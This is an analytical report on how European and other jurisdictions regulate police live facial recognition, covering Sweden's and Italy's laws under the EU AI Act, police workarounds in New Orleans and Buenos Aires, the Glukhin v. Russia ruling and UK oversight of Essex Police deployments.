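The Swedish law, printed in the official gazette as Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om användning av AI-system för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid för brottsbekämpande ändamål* (2026), lets the national police and the Security Service use live recognition when it is absolutely necessary to find a particular person. That person must be one of the following:

- a suspected victim of kidnapping, human trafficking or sexual exploitation
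- a missing person whom police suspect to be the victim of a crime
- someone who poses an imminent risk of committing a serious crime that endangers another person's life or safety
- a suspect in a crime on the AI Act's list that can carry at least four years in prison
- someone convicted of such a crime who has a sentence to serve

Parts of Sweden's new law are narrower than the Act. The Act lets police search for any missing person, but Swedish police cannot use the law to find someone with dementia who has wandered off unless they suspect a crime. The Act also allows live use against a foreseeable terrorist attack, while Sweden requires an imminent risk from a particular person. For suspects, the Swedish law reaches the Act's limit and may slightly exceed it, because it also covers attempts, preparation and conspiracy that can carry four years in prison, which the Act's list of offences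 does not mention.

When police want to investigate or prosecute a crime, a prosecutor applies for a permit and a court decides. When they want to prevent a crime or enforce a sentence, the police apply and a prosecutor decides. Each permit must name the person, the purpose, the period and the area, and it lasts at most a month. In an emergency, police may start before they have a permit, under the same 24-hour rule as in the Act.

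A watchlist of one person reduces false alerts far more than it protects privacy. Suppose police search for one man by running cameras for 30 days at a station with 90,000 travellers a day. The system scans 2.7 million faces, more than half of what the Met scanned in the first nine and a half months of 2026. At the false match rate of 1 in 20 million used in the earlier examples, the chance of any false alert during the month is about 13%. A list of 18,000 people, the size used in London, would produce about 2,400 false alerts. Sweden has therefore nearly removed the risk of a wrongful stop, but whoever approves the period and the area still determines the scale of the scanning.

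The law also does not limit how many permits can cover the same cameras at once. Five hundred permits for one station would amount to a watchlist of 500 people, although a prosecutor or court would have examined each name. In London, nobody outside the police does this.

In secret surveillance cases, Swedish courts appoint a lawyer to defend the privacy of people who cannot be heard. The new law on live facial recognition excludes that rule and makes the procedure written, so nobody represents the crowd when a court considers an application. Police must eventually notify anyone they find through an investigation, unless secrecy or another exception prevents it. The law does not require the publication of statistics, so the public depends on the annual reports that the EU AI Act requires.

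### Italy's live rules

Italy's interior ministry wanted live facial recognition long before the AI Act. Statewatch's *Italy* records that the data protection authority ruled the ministry's system, SARI Real Time, unlawful in April 2021 because it had no legal basis. Legislative Decree 160 of 2026 provides that legal basis. NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026) reports that the official gazette published the decree on 15 September.

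Italy's main provision on live use, Article 8, covers specific threats, missing people, and victims of abduction, trafficking and sexual exploitation. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition*, police chiefs, provincial commanders or the heads of central services apply to the public prosecutor in the district capital. The permit must define the area and the people sought, and police must build a separate reference database for each purpose, so a single city-wide list like the Met's would not qualify. Suspects appear to come under a separate rule in the code of criminal procedure. A submission to parliament, *Osservazioni e raccomandazioni in materia di utilizzo di intelligenza artificiale* (2026), asked legislators to remove drug trafficking from the permitted live uses, which suggests that the draft included it.

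| | AI Act's limit | Sweden | Italy, Article 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing people | Any | Only suspected crime victims | Yes |
| Threats | Imminent threat to life, or foreseeable terrorist attack | Imminent risk from a particular person | Specific threats |
| Who decides | Judge or independent authority | Court or prosecutor, depending on purpose | Prosecutor |
| Longest permit | As long as strictly necessary | One month | 15 days, extendable by 15 |

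It is an open legal question whether prosecutors are independent enough to authorise police use of live facial recognition. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about phone records in Estonia, that a prosecutor who directs an investigation cannot also authorise police access to the data. But the AI Act also accepts authorisation by a "judicial authority", and in cases about arrest warrants the same court has accepted prosecutors as judicial authorities where ministers cannot give them orders. Italian prosecutors belong to the judiciary and do not take orders from the government. Il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026) reported checks by both a prosecutor and a judge, while Il Sole 24 Ore mentions only the prosecutor. The two may be describing different uses, since Il Sole 24 Ore was writing about Article 8. Sweden has reduced the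 legal risk by sending every prosecutor's application to a court.

Padella (2026), in *Il Grande Fratello d'Italia*, an essay for a Rome research centre, objects that in an emergency police can start using live facial recognition after only telling the prosecutor, even orally, whereas the Act requires prior authorisation. Padella omits the Act's emergency rule, which also lets police start first. An oral notice would breach the Act only if police did not properly request authorisation within 24 hours.

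A more serious weakness is the rule on data from scans that the prosecutor never approved. Police must switch off the system and delete everything, "without prejudice to data lawfully obtained on another legal basis". Il Sole 24 Ore reported that the text approved in August did not say which legal bases count. The data protection authority had asked for them to be specified in July, when it gave the draft conditional support. Deletion is the main penalty for skipping authorisation, so if police can keep the useful results anyway, they lose little by not asking.

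Antigone, an Italian rights organisation, wanted the government to go beyond the European minimum wherever the Act lets countries be stricter. Camera dei Deputati's *Atto del Governo n. 418* (2026), the draft sent to the lower house in June, instead states in its opening article that the rules on policing add no obligations to those in the Act.

### Collect now, search later

The biggest dispute in Italy was about Article 10, which does not concern live recognition. *EU warns Italy over facial recognition* (Magenta, 2026) describes a draft that would let police collect biometric data on everyone passing through sensitive places, such as squares, stadiums and public events, and keep it for seven days. If someone committed a crime, police could then search the stored data. At a station with 90,000 travellers a day, police would hold up to 630,000 records at any time.

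The government argued that collecting and recognising are separate stages, and that biometric processing would happen only after an offence. Whether that is true depends on what the system stores. Many cities routinely keep ordinary video for a week, and no face in it becomes a template until an investigator runs a search. But if the software extracts templates as people walk past, it has already processed every face, and only the comparison happens later. The data protection authority wanted the text to say explicitly that analysis could take place only after a crime, and thought it defined the places too broadly.

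Under the AI Act, a system is "real-time" only if capture, comparison and identification all happen without significant delay. A system that captures faces and compares them days later is outside the ban on live facial recognition, however many people it records. Padella (2026), in *AI Act all'italiana*, calls this an evasion of the Act's separate ban on untargeted scraping of facial images. The Italian draft supports his argument, because it defines such scraping as the indiscriminate, large-scale extraction of facial images by AI from the internet or closed-circuit television to create or expand a facial recognition database. A week's worth of searchable faces from a stadium looks much like that. The government's best reply is probably that police own these cameras and delete the data after a week, so nobody is building a lasting database.

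A Commission spokesperson said in July that the Act bans live identification in public "barring strictly limited exceptions", and that nobody should use AI to monitor people's daily movements. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, said the decree risked allowing mass collection of biometric data and announced a question to the Commission. Opposition parties protested outside the prime minister's office. The cabinet approved the decree on 4 August with some changes, which Il Sole 24 Ore calls a partial reversal. Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026) attributes the changes to the EU's warning.

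The best-documented change, made under pressure from Brussels, is to later searches. The original wording let police run them without asking anyone. Cimmarusti's *Real-time facial recognition* reports that the revised version requires police to ask a prosecutor within 24 hours of switching the system on, and to delete the results if the prosecutor refuses, unless they are evidence of a crime. This is stricter than the Act, which will allow 48 hours, and it applies 14 months earlier. But il Giornale reported that the approved version still allowed "images", rather than biometric data, to be stored for seven days, with a promise that there would be no permanent biometric archive.

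### The same search, live and an hour later

Much depends on the delay between filming people and comparing their faces. Suppose police have a photograph of a man suspected of stealing phones, and cameras cover a station square that 5,000 people cross between 3 pm and 4 pm. The software could compare each face with his photograph as people walk past, or an officer could run the same software on the recording at 5 pm.

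| | Live, 3 pm to 4 pm | Recording, searched at 5 pm |
|---|---|---|
| Faces compared with the photograph | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| If he is suspected of theft | Banned, whatever national law allows | Possible |
| If he is suspected of armed robbery | Possible where national law allows it | Possible |
| Approval under the AI Act | Judge or independent authority, normally before use | Binding decision of a judicial or administrative authority, requested up to 48 hours after use, from December 2027 |
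| Approval in Italy | Judicial authority, normally before use | Prosecutor, asked within 24 hours |
| What police gain | They can stop him in the square | They learn when he passed and which way he went |

Live and retrospective searches of the same footage process the same strangers' faces. The Act sets no minimum length for a significant delay, but a short artificial lag does not lift the ban. One search of an hour-old recording would probably count as retrospective. A force that searched every hour's video as soon as the hour ended, all day and every day, would find it harder to argue that its searches were retrospective.

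The ban on live facial recognition works much as its drafters intended when police are trying to catch a thief on the move, because an hour's delay removes most of the benefit. But the delay doesn't hinder police who want to find out who attended a demonstration, because the list of names is just as useful two days later.

In one Austrian case, police automatically compared a photograph from a protest with a database of more than 600,000 faces, which led to a criminal investigation of an innocent person. The country's data protection authority ruled the search unlawful, according to *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition* by epicenter.works, the digital rights group that complained. Data protection law remains the main check on such searches until the AI Act's rules apply.

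### Hungary and the Pride march

Hungary made the most far-reaching change, which also relied on searching pictures. In March 2025, six weeks after the EU ban took effect, its parliament banned assemblies that breach the country's law against showing homosexuality to minors, a measure aimed at Budapest Pride. Attending one became a minor offence with a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500). The same package let police use facial recognition for every minor offence. Previously, they could use it only for those punishable by detention.

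Hungarian police can identify people without a camera linked to a watchlist by sending a picture to a state forensic institute, which compares it with official photographs such as those on identity documents. Civil liberties groups argued that if results came back during a march, this would be live identification for an offence far outside the AI Act's list of serious crimes. If police waited until the following week, the ban on live use would probably not apply, so the list would not stop Hungary from using a face search to fine people for attending. Human rights law would still be an obstacle.

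The law had been extended to more purposes and more people, but the march still went ahead in June 2025 with more than 100,000 people. Police said in July that they would not take action against those who had attended. The size of the crowd and the political damage from fining it probably protected the marchers more than any legal limit did.

### Other ways round the ban

Some searches fall outside the ban even when they are live. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that, under the Commission's guidelines, the ban does not apply to searches for missing people in countries where such searches are an administrative task, not a criminal one. They do not count as law enforcement there, so general data protection law governs them instead. A government in one of these countries could therefore search live for missing people without adopting the Act's first exception. Sweden's new law does not cover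 a search for the man with dementia, but the ban may not cover it either.

National security is a wider gap, because the AI Act does not cover systems that authorities use exclusively for national security, defence or military purposes. Sweden's law similarly applies to the Security Service only where the country's law on criminal data governs the work. The AI Act applies to a camera that police also use for ordinary crime, but not to one that a security service uses only for national security. Any such use would be secret, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

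The Act also leaves a gap at border controls, which it does not count as publicly accessible. Britain's experience at Holyhead suggests that ports are an attractive place for police to start using live facial recognition, because travellers expect checks there and the watchlist can be short. The exclusion does not cover a whole airport or station, because anyone can enter the departure hall.

### Frankfurt, Prague and the French cameras

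In July 2025, the German state of Hesse switched on live facial recognition in the district around Frankfurt's main station, five years after the federal interior ministry decided against installing the technology tested in Berlin. Hesse's police law allows searches for missing people, victims of crimes such as trafficking, and people who pose a terrorist threat, and requires a judge's order. A division of powers unrelated to facial recognition kept this permission narrow. German states can make rules for preventing danger, but criminal procedure is a federal matter, so Hesse could not have allowed a general search for suspects.

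Czech police switched off their facial recognition cameras at Prague's airport in August 2025, after using them since 2018. Iuridicum Remedium, a Czech digital rights group that had campaigned against the cameras, credits the AI Act, because the country had passed no law to permit live use. This is the clearest known case of the Act's ban stopping a system, though the police took about six months to comply. Complaints are one way to speed up compliance, and EDRi advised campaigners in 2024 that the Act gives anyone the right to complain to the authority that enforces it.

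France, by contrast, banned facial recognition in the camera software it allowed for the 2024 Olympics. A 2023 law let the software watch security cameras for eight kinds of event, including abandoned luggage, a fallen person, dangerous crowding and someone going the wrong way, in an experiment due to end in March 2025. *Facial Recognition CCTV Ban* (2026), published by CaraComp, a company that sells face-matching software, reports that a new law, the *loi Ripost*, extends the restriction on facial recognition to 31 December 2030. If the experiment also continues until then, it will have lasted more than seven years instead of the planned period of under two.

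The extension moved the end date but kept the ban on facial recognition. A ban is easy to check because a camera either identifies people or does not, whereas ministers are tempted to extend an end date just as the equipment starts to look useful. The ban still protects less than it seems to. According to CaraComp, investigators can later compare a face from the footage with TAJ, the French police database of criminal records.

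### Strict exceptions or a legal basis?

Italy best supports EDRi's prediction that the Act would legitimise live recognition. The ministry's live system was stopped in 2021 because it lacked a legal basis, which a 2026 decree implementing the Act then provided. McConvey (2026), in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition*, reported the start in October and said the EU's rights agency was monitoring concerns about privacy and surveillance.

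The Commission can fairly answer that Italy could always have passed such a law, and that without the Act it could have passed a broader one. The Swedish and Italian rules on live use are both far narrower than the Met's policy, and neither would let police use a van in a shopping street to look for 18,000 people. Italy also changed its decree after a warning from Brussels, before police had used it.

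Both views fit the evidence so far because they concern different limits. The ban has restricted the purposes for which police may scan people live, but it has not stopped governments from adopting live recognition for the permitted purposes. It places much weaker limits on searches of recordings, where Hungary widened its rules and Italy planned its largest collection of faces.

How strictly authorities apply the exceptions is still unknown, because none in the EU appears to have published how many live authorisations it has granted or refused. By early December 2026, the Swedish law had been in force for five months and the Italian decree for two. The submission to the Italian parliament asked for an annual report on how police use the technology and how it affects rights. A useful report would give the number of requests, refusals and emergency starts, and the number of days and cameras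 each permit covered, because a single Swedish permit can cover an afternoon in one street or a month at a busy station.

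## Where written limits were broken: New Orleans, Buenos Aires and Moscow

The EU's new laws are too recent for anyone to have compared them closely with what police do, but outsiders have made that comparison in three non-EU cities. A newspaper made it in New Orleans, and litigants and a judge made it in Buenos Aires. In Moscow, an arrested protester took his case to the European Court of Human Rights. The evidence suggests that the authorities in New Orleans and Buenos Aires broke rules that had not changed, whereas most of the growth in Britain happened under rules that already allowed it or that the authorities rewrote first.

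### New Orleans: the rule and the route around it

The New Orleans City Council banned facial recognition in 2020. For years, police had denied using it, on the grounds that the city did not own the software. *City releases dozens of pages of emails*, an article by the local news site The Lens, describes emails showing that the state police had given city police access since at least 2018.

In July 2022, after a rise in murders, the council partly lifted the ban. Police could use the technology to investigate 39 violent crimes, including murder, rape and stalking, according to Insurance Journal's *New Orleans Mayor OKs Facial Recognition Use for Cops* (2022). They could not use it as a "surveillance tool" to track people in public. For each search, an officer had to send a still image to a state-run centre in Baton Rouge, where trained examiners compared it with a database and returned a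 match only if two of them agreed. The department also had to report its requests to the council every quarter. The council had wanted a judge to approve each request, but The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022) reports that the council dropped the idea when the city's criminal court judges objected that they did not yet understand the technology.

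Officers soon began getting live face matches from a private camera network instead. Project NOLA, a nonprofit founded in 2009 by former police officer Bryan Lagarde, runs about 5,000 cameras on bars, shops, churches and homes, and about 200 of them can recognise faces. When one of these matched a passer-by with the group's list of wanted people, the system sent the person's name and location to an app on officers' phones. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) dates the start of these alerts to early 2023, a few months after the council set its limits. Police did not own the cameras, had no contract with the group and could not add names to the list themselves.

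The newspaper found that the cameras had played a part in dozens of arrests, including at least four in which the person was charged only with nonviolent crimes. None of these cases appeared in the department's reports to the council. In one case, a detective investigating a phone snatching sent Lagarde pictures of the thief. Project NOLA searched by his clothing to find better footage, then used face matching to suggest a name. Once police had a warrant, Lagarde put the man on the watchlist. A few days later, the cameras detected him in the French Quarter and alerted officers, who arrested him. The police report credited Lagarde with helping to identify the man but did not mention the facial recognition or the live alert.

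Some officials argued that none of this broke the ordinance. Jason Williams, the district attorney, said a tip from Lagarde was "no different than Miss Johnson looking out of her window" and reporting a crime. The comparison has some force when Lagarde acts on his own. Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) reports that he enters people's details after the authorities publicly announce that they are wanted, and nobody had forbidden a private group to do that. But the comparison fails when a detective supplies the photograph. The department had no facial recognition software of its own in 2022, so the council wrote its rules for requests to an outside body, and those rules would have covered almost nothing if asking someone else to run a search did not count as using the technology.

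The approved route was also slow and rarely produced results. According to records police gave the council, it had led to one arrest since October 2022, whereas Project NOLA claimed at least 34. The group's figure comes from its own Facebook posts, and the city kept no count that could confirm it. Even if the true number were a third of that, officers would have had good reason to prefer the app. Requiring a judge's approval would probably not have stopped them from using it, because a judge can refuse only the requests that officers make.

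Nobody has published how often the alerts were wrong. NPR's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans* (2025) reported that Project NOLA's "hot lists" held about 250 people, and Lagarde said that busy days brought hundreds of hits. In London, a list some 70 times as long produces about ten alerts per deployment. The New Orleans cameras run all day, and one person walking through the French Quarter may set off several of them. This could explain much of the difference, and false matches could explain some of it. Without a log that separates repeat alerts from false matches, neither the police nor the people stopped can tell how far to trust an alert.

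### What the pause stopped

Anne Kirkpatrick, the New Orleans police superintendent, told Project NOLA on 8 April 2025 to turn off the automatic alerts until she was sure they were lawful. A captain had raised the problem in an internal review. Reporters had been requesting records about the alerts since February, so it is unclear how much their requests influenced her decision. They published the story in May.

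The pause ended only one way of getting alerts to police. Project NOLA's staff still received them and phoned, texted and emailed police the locations of wanted people. In December Lagarde was still sending the department what he called "unsolicited" tips, and he continued to run searches for state and federal agencies.

Officers were also still sending Lagarde photographs in November 2025 so that he could locate suspects, according to emails that the privacy researcher Matthew Wollenweber obtained through public records requests. In *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Stanley (2026) says the department dismissed Wollenweber's complaints because sending a photograph was not a "use" of facial recognition. Police had relied on a similar argument before 2020.

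The emails end in November, but Stanley presumes that the practice continued into 2026. That is reasonable, since police stopped answering Wollenweber's requests for later records. The emails concern searches that officers requested, not automatic alerts. Those alerts were still off in December, according to Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended*, although Project NOLA had by then restored officers' access to its ordinary live video.

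Kirkpatrick, who wanted live alerts, also tried to change the rule. *Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025) describes a proposed ordinance that would have authorised Project NOLA's system. The council postponed the vote several times, and in August 2025 Oliver Thomas, one of the sponsors, withdrew the ordinance for further study. A plan for the city to run its own live system also stalled. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana told NPR that people feared federal or state authorities would take it over, especially for immigration enforcement.

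The council does not appear to have passed any new law on facial recognition since. In August 2026 it ordered quarterly public reports on police drones, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026). The 2022 limits have survived because councillors declined to loosen them, even after police had shown how useful the wider system could be. But nobody has made the police apply those limits to the requests they send to Lagarde.

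### Buenos Aires: millions of records for a list of fugitives

Buenos Aires started its Fugitive Facial Recognition System on 25 April 2019, according to the court judgment *O.D.I.A. y otros contra GCBA sobre amparo* (2022). *Controles al reconocimiento facial* (Abel, 2026) recalls that when the head of the city government presented the system, the city promised to use it only to find fugitives from justice. The written rule was nearly as narrow. According to a decision by Argentina's public prosecution service (Ministerio Público Fiscal, 2023), the system could search for people whom a court had ordered police to find and who were on CONARC, the national list of fugitives. It could also carry out tasks that prosecutors or courts requested. Adding anyone else's picture required a court order. This was stricter than the Metropolitan Police's policy, which lets officers list suspects whom no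 court has considered.

The system took the names from CONARC and the faces from Renaper, the national registry that issues Argentina's identity documents. The city was allowed to request a person's biometric data from Renaper only if that person was on the CONARC list.

A digital rights group, the Observatorio de Derecho Informático Argentino (O.D.I.A.), sued the city, and the human rights organisation CELS joined the case. While gathering evidence, the court compared the city's requests for data with the list of fugitives. Tomás Griffa, a lawyer for CELS, told Canal Abierto's *Revés judicial para el gran hermano porteño* (2023) that the city had accessed the biometric data of several million people, although only about 40,000 were on the list. Biometric Update's *Argentine judge demands answers on how police got irregular biometrics access*, repeating Argentine press reports, says the city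 accessed the data of seven million people when the list had fewer than 50,000. The exact numbers are uncertain, because the first account comes from a party to the case and the second is second-hand. By either account, the city obtained data on dozens of people, perhaps more than a hundred, for each fugitive it was allowed to look for.

Judge Roberto Gallardo found that the city of Buenos Aires had obtained data on President Alberto Fernández, Vice-President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner and Estela Carlotto, who leads the Grandmothers of the Plaza de Mayo, a human rights group. El Marplatense's *La Justicia detectó el uso irregular de datos biométricos en CABA* reports that the city also obtained data on many other public figures. Gallardo suspended the facial recognition system in April 2022.

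The city's security minister, Marcelo D'Alessandro, called the order malicious. According to La Nación's *La justicia obligó al gobierno porteño a suspender el sistema*, he said the system searched only for fugitives, had been off since April 2020 because of the pandemic, and was unrelated to the registry requests. Part of this is plausible, because police check people's identities for many reasons, and a request for the president's data does not prove that the cameras were ever used to look for him.

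But Griffa said the city had obtained the data under an agreement it signed to run the facial recognition system. If that is right, D'Alessandro's defence applies only to the cameras, and the city would still have used access granted for finding fugitives to look up people who were not fugitives. Griffa also said an expert examination of the system itself had supported the claimants.

In July 2022 Buenos Aires's highest court removed Gallardo from the case and upheld the city's challenge to his suspension order, according to La Nación's *Reconocimiento facial* (2022). On 7 September, however, the replacement judge ruled that the city had implemented the system unconstitutionally. Badillo stresses in *Judge declares Buenos Aires’ Fugitive Facial Recognition System Unconstitutional* that the ruling treated privacy and data protection as rights of collective importance, not just individual rights.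 The Court of Appeal in the Cardiff case had taken nearly the opposite view when it declined to add up many small intrusions. The Argentine approach makes breaches easier to find, because an organisation acting for the public as a whole has less need to show that the cameras scanned a particular person.

An appeal court also ruled against the city on 28 April 2023. In *Sistema de reconocimiento facial de prófugos*, a legal commentary on the judgment, Costa argues that the court overlooked some issues, including how the city bought the software and the secrecy surrounding it. The latest clear report of the system's status is Brodersen's *Reconocimiento facial* (2025), published in the newspaper Clarín at the end of December 2025, which described the system as still suspended. Brodersen also reported that several Argentine provinces were adopting similar systems, so the ruling did not settle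 the question nationally.

By the city's own account, the cameras had run for only about a year. The court discovered what had happened to the data two years later, through a lawsuit that gave a judge the power to demand the records. The registry could have caught the problem on the day it began by checking each request against CONARC and refusing those that did not match.

### Moscow: almost no limit to break

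Moscow equipped more than 3,000 street cameras with live facial recognition in September 2017 and added cameras in the underground the next year. Nikolay Glukhin later rode the underground with a life-size cardboard figure of a political activist whose case had caused a public outcry. Police found pictures of his one-man protest on Telegram. By his account, summarised in *Glukhin v. Russia* by the Estonian human rights guide Inimõiguste giid, they used facial recognition to identify him from screenshots, collected video from the stations he had passed through, and several days later used live recognition to find and arrest him. The offence was failing to notify the authorities of a solo demonstration.

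Glukhin could not prove that police had used facial recognition to identify him. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that they had, because nothing else explained how quickly they identified him and the Russian government did not deny it. The court also noted many reports of Russian police using facial recognition to identify other protesters. A claimant might have lost for lack of proof if the government had denied using it or police had taken much longer to find him.

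The judges held unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and freedom of expression. They said that police use of facial recognition needs detailed rules on its scope and application, and strong safeguards against abuse and arbitrariness, and that live use increases the need for safeguards. Russian law did not limit the situations in which police could use the technology, their purposes or the kinds of people they could target. The government did not point to any authorisation procedure, supervision or remedy for those affected. So although Glukhin's arrest violated the European Convention on Human Rights, it may not have broken any Russian rule on facial recognition.

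In *Glukhin v. Russia*, an analysis on the blog Strasbourg Observers, Cocito (2024) points out that the court did not ban facial recognition. On her reading, indiscriminately identifying protesters violates human rights unless detailed rules and adequate safeguards are in place, so a government that wrote them could still do it. But a better-drafted law alone would probably not have saved this conviction. Although the judges strongly doubted that Russian law was good enough, they based their ruling on the lack of any "pressing social need" to process the data of a peaceful protester who had endangered nobody. A Hungarian court asked to uphold a fine against someone identified by a face search as attending a banned march would have to address that reasoning, however carefully parliament had worded the law.

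The ruling probably changed little in Moscow. Russia had already left the Convention system, and the court's authority over it covers only events before 16 September 2022, as Biometric Update's *ECJ hits Russia with human rights violations due to facial recognition use* notes. The judgment matters more to the remaining members, including Britain and every EU state.

### How each limit failed

| | New Orleans | Buenos Aires | Moscow |
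|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on use | Listed violent crimes, through a state centre | Fugitives sought by a court | Almost none in national law |
| Weak point | A private operator outside the rule | Access to data on far more people than the watchlist held | A law that allowed nearly any use |
| What widened, against the written rule | Agencies, devices and purposes | People whose data the city obtained | Nothing, because there was no rule to exceed |
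| What exposed it | Public records and arrest files | Evidence gathered by a court | The speed of an arrest and the government's silence |

Each weakness needs a different remedy. New Orleans would have to regulate what officers do with matches made by others, including matches they did not ask for. Buenos Aires had a clear rule but lacked a technical barrier to keep the city out of the rest of the registry. Russia would have needed a list of permitted purposes and offences before any court or journalist could judge police conduct against it.

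The EU's AI Act is strongest against the kind of use seen in Moscow, because its closed list of offences leaves out unauthorised protest. It also covers bodies that act on behalf of the police. That would include a private operator searching for a face from a detective's photograph, but perhaps not one that sends police tips on its own initiative. The Act does much less about the problem in Argentina, because it restricts whom police may look for with live cameras, while their access to identity registers depends mainly on data protection law.

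Case reports like these show how breaches happen, but not how common they are. Four American states and at least 19 cities elsewhere in the country bar their police from live facial recognition, according to The Washington Post. The newspaper had also found officers in Austin and San Francisco getting round bans by asking neighbouring forces to run searches for them. Nobody can calculate a rate from these findings, because reporters and litigants look where they already suspect something, and any breaches elsewhere go uncounted.

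Some jurisdictions have shown restraint, although this attracts less attention. Stanley notes that Chicago and Detroit paid for live systems but never turned them on after seeing how much opposition there would be. Of three small American jurisdictions that installed a few such cameras, two quickly backed off. Because these were decisions not to start, they are little evidence of whether police stay within their limits once they begin using the technology.

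Strict rules also make breaches easier to find. Cameras in the French Quarter caused a scandal when they scanned passers-by for wanted people and alerted nearby officers, because the council had forbidden it. Police do the same in Oxford Street under a policy that permits it. Counting known breaches would therefore make New Orleans look worse than London, even though London's watchlist is far longer.

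## Which oversight bodies changed what police did

An oversight body can expose a breach without making the police stop, so the simplest way to compare these bodies is to check whether deployments stopped, shrank or changed after each one acted, and for how long. This test can miss successes, because a force that drops a plan to avoid trouble with a regulator leaves no record of it. It can also wrongly credit a body that acted just before police stopped for another reason.

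| Body | Power | Trigger | What changed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court of Appeal, England and Wales | Can declare use unlawful | Bridges's lawsuit | South Wales Police stopped, then rewrote its rules | Two years at most |
| Courts in Buenos Aires | Can suspend a system | Lawsuit by rights groups | A system already off since 2020 stayed off | At least until December 2025 |
| Czech police, under the EU ban | Ban in law | AI Act took effect | Airport cameras went off | Since August 2025 |
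| Essex Police itself | Command of its own vans | Early test findings | Deployments stopped | August 2025 to April 2026 |
| Information Commissioner | Can order an organisation to stop using data | Its own audit programme | Set a condition for Essex's return | Until April 2026 |
| Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner | Advice and reports | None specific | No known stop | None |
| Equality and Human Rights Commission | Investigations and court action | Thompson's lawsuit | No known stop | None |
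| London Policing Ethics Panel | Advice | The Met's trials | No known stop | None |
| Newham and Islington councils | Motions that do not bind the police | Council votes | Nothing in Newham; possibly one quiet year in Islington | 2025, in Islington |
| Scottish Parliament committee | Reports | A police plan to adopt the technology | Police did not start live use | Since 2020 |

### Essex: a pause that the force chose

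Essex Police deployed live facial recognition 77 times in a little over a year, ending on 26 August 2025. The public did not learn why the force had stopped until March 2026, when the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published its audit of the force.

Accounts differ on whether the audit caused the pause. Essex Police told Wilding and Booth that it had found potential bias and decided to pause while it reviewed the results with its supplier and sought a software update. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) also says the force paused before the audit. But Biometric Update, reporting an announcement by the software company Corsight, says the deployments stopped for the audit. The dates support the force's account, because the auditors did not arrive until November, nearly three months after the last deployment.

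The regulator may still have influenced the decision. On 20 August, six days before the vans last went out, ICO (2025) publicised its audit of South Wales Police and Gwent Police as increased scrutiny. A force with worrying early results would have had reason to expect similar questions. This influence is only an inference from the dates, and neither Welsh force is known to have stopped using the cameras after its own audit.

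The ICO's clearest effect was on the conditions for Essex Police to resume live facial recognition. According to Computer Weekly, the ICO said in its audit that Essex had to reduce the risks before deploying again. It also warned other forces to have safeguards against bias in place. It did not order Essex to stop, although it has that power. In February 2024 it ordered Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres, to stop scanning employees' faces to record attendance, but it does not appear to have issued such an order to a police force over live facial recognition.

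Before returning in April 2026, Essex updated its software and camera settings and raised the minimum face size, but kept the same threshold. It also said it had revised its policies and procedures, without giving details.

By about the end of July the force had scanned 353,000 faces in 22 deployments. Officers intervened after 143 of the 173 alerts and made 57 arrests. Essex was still deploying the system five or six times a month, but scanned about 16,000 faces per deployment instead of 34,000. The larger minimum face size may explain part of the drop, because it makes the software ignore people further from the camera. Fewer scans may therefore not mean that fewer people walked past.

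Corsight stressed that none of the 173 alerts was false, but Essex had recorded only four false alerts in its first 2.6 million scans. At that rate, 353,000 scans would produce about half a false alert on average, with a 58% chance of none even if the software had not improved. The result also doesn't show whether the system still recognises Black people on the watchlist more often than others, as the Cambridge study found. Testing that would mean sending actors past the cameras again with the new settings, and neither Essex nor Corsight appears to have published such a test.

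### 2.5 million scans before the evidence

Big Brother Watch warned in 2025 that Essex Police had not checked its software's accuracy. After the audit came out, the group said its warning had been proved right only after the cameras had scanned 2.5 million people. That figure must count scans, not individuals, because the police area has about 1.9 million residents and the system deletes the faces it would need to recognise repeat visitors. That is still a very large number of scans using software that no independent body had tested on Essex's own cameras.

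The strongest evidence against the oversight system is that Essex repeated an earlier force's mistake. Four years after the Court of Appeal ruled that a force could not rely on its supplier to meet its equality duty, Essex began regular deployments using its supplier's accuracy figures. Nobody had to approve its evidence before it deployed, and the ICO's auditors arrived 15 months later.

Defenders of the system could argue that it worked in the end. Essex commissioned independent researchers, raised the risks with its strategic board, stopped without being ordered to and published embarrassing results. It also recorded very few false alerts, so few people were wrongly stopped.

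That defence depends on Essex having chosen to test its system. Without the Cambridge test, the handful of false alerts would have given the force no visible reason to stop. A force that never commissions a street test could keep using a system with the same fault indefinitely. Essex was also slow to act on its own test. The actors walked past the vans in February 2025 and deployments continued until late August, so if the pace of scanning was steady, about half of the scans came after the test. The force has not said when it first saw the results. The scans therefore count against the oversight system, mainly because no rule required the evidence before deployment.

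### Commissioners, advisers and councils

The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner reviews how police keep DNA and fingerprints and encourages public bodies to follow a government code on cameras. The commissioner can inspect, advise and publish reports, but cannot order a police force to stop using live facial recognition.

Ministers did not treat the post as urgent. In 2022 the government said it would remove "duplication" between the commissioner and the ICO. Fraser Sampson, then Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, called this a decent job only half done (*Professor Sampson praises government on a decent job*, 2022). Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that the camera side of the post was vacant from August 2024 until 1 November 2025, when William Webster, a professor at the University of Stirling,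 took over. Essex's regular deployments began in the same month as the vacancy and ended before the post was filled.

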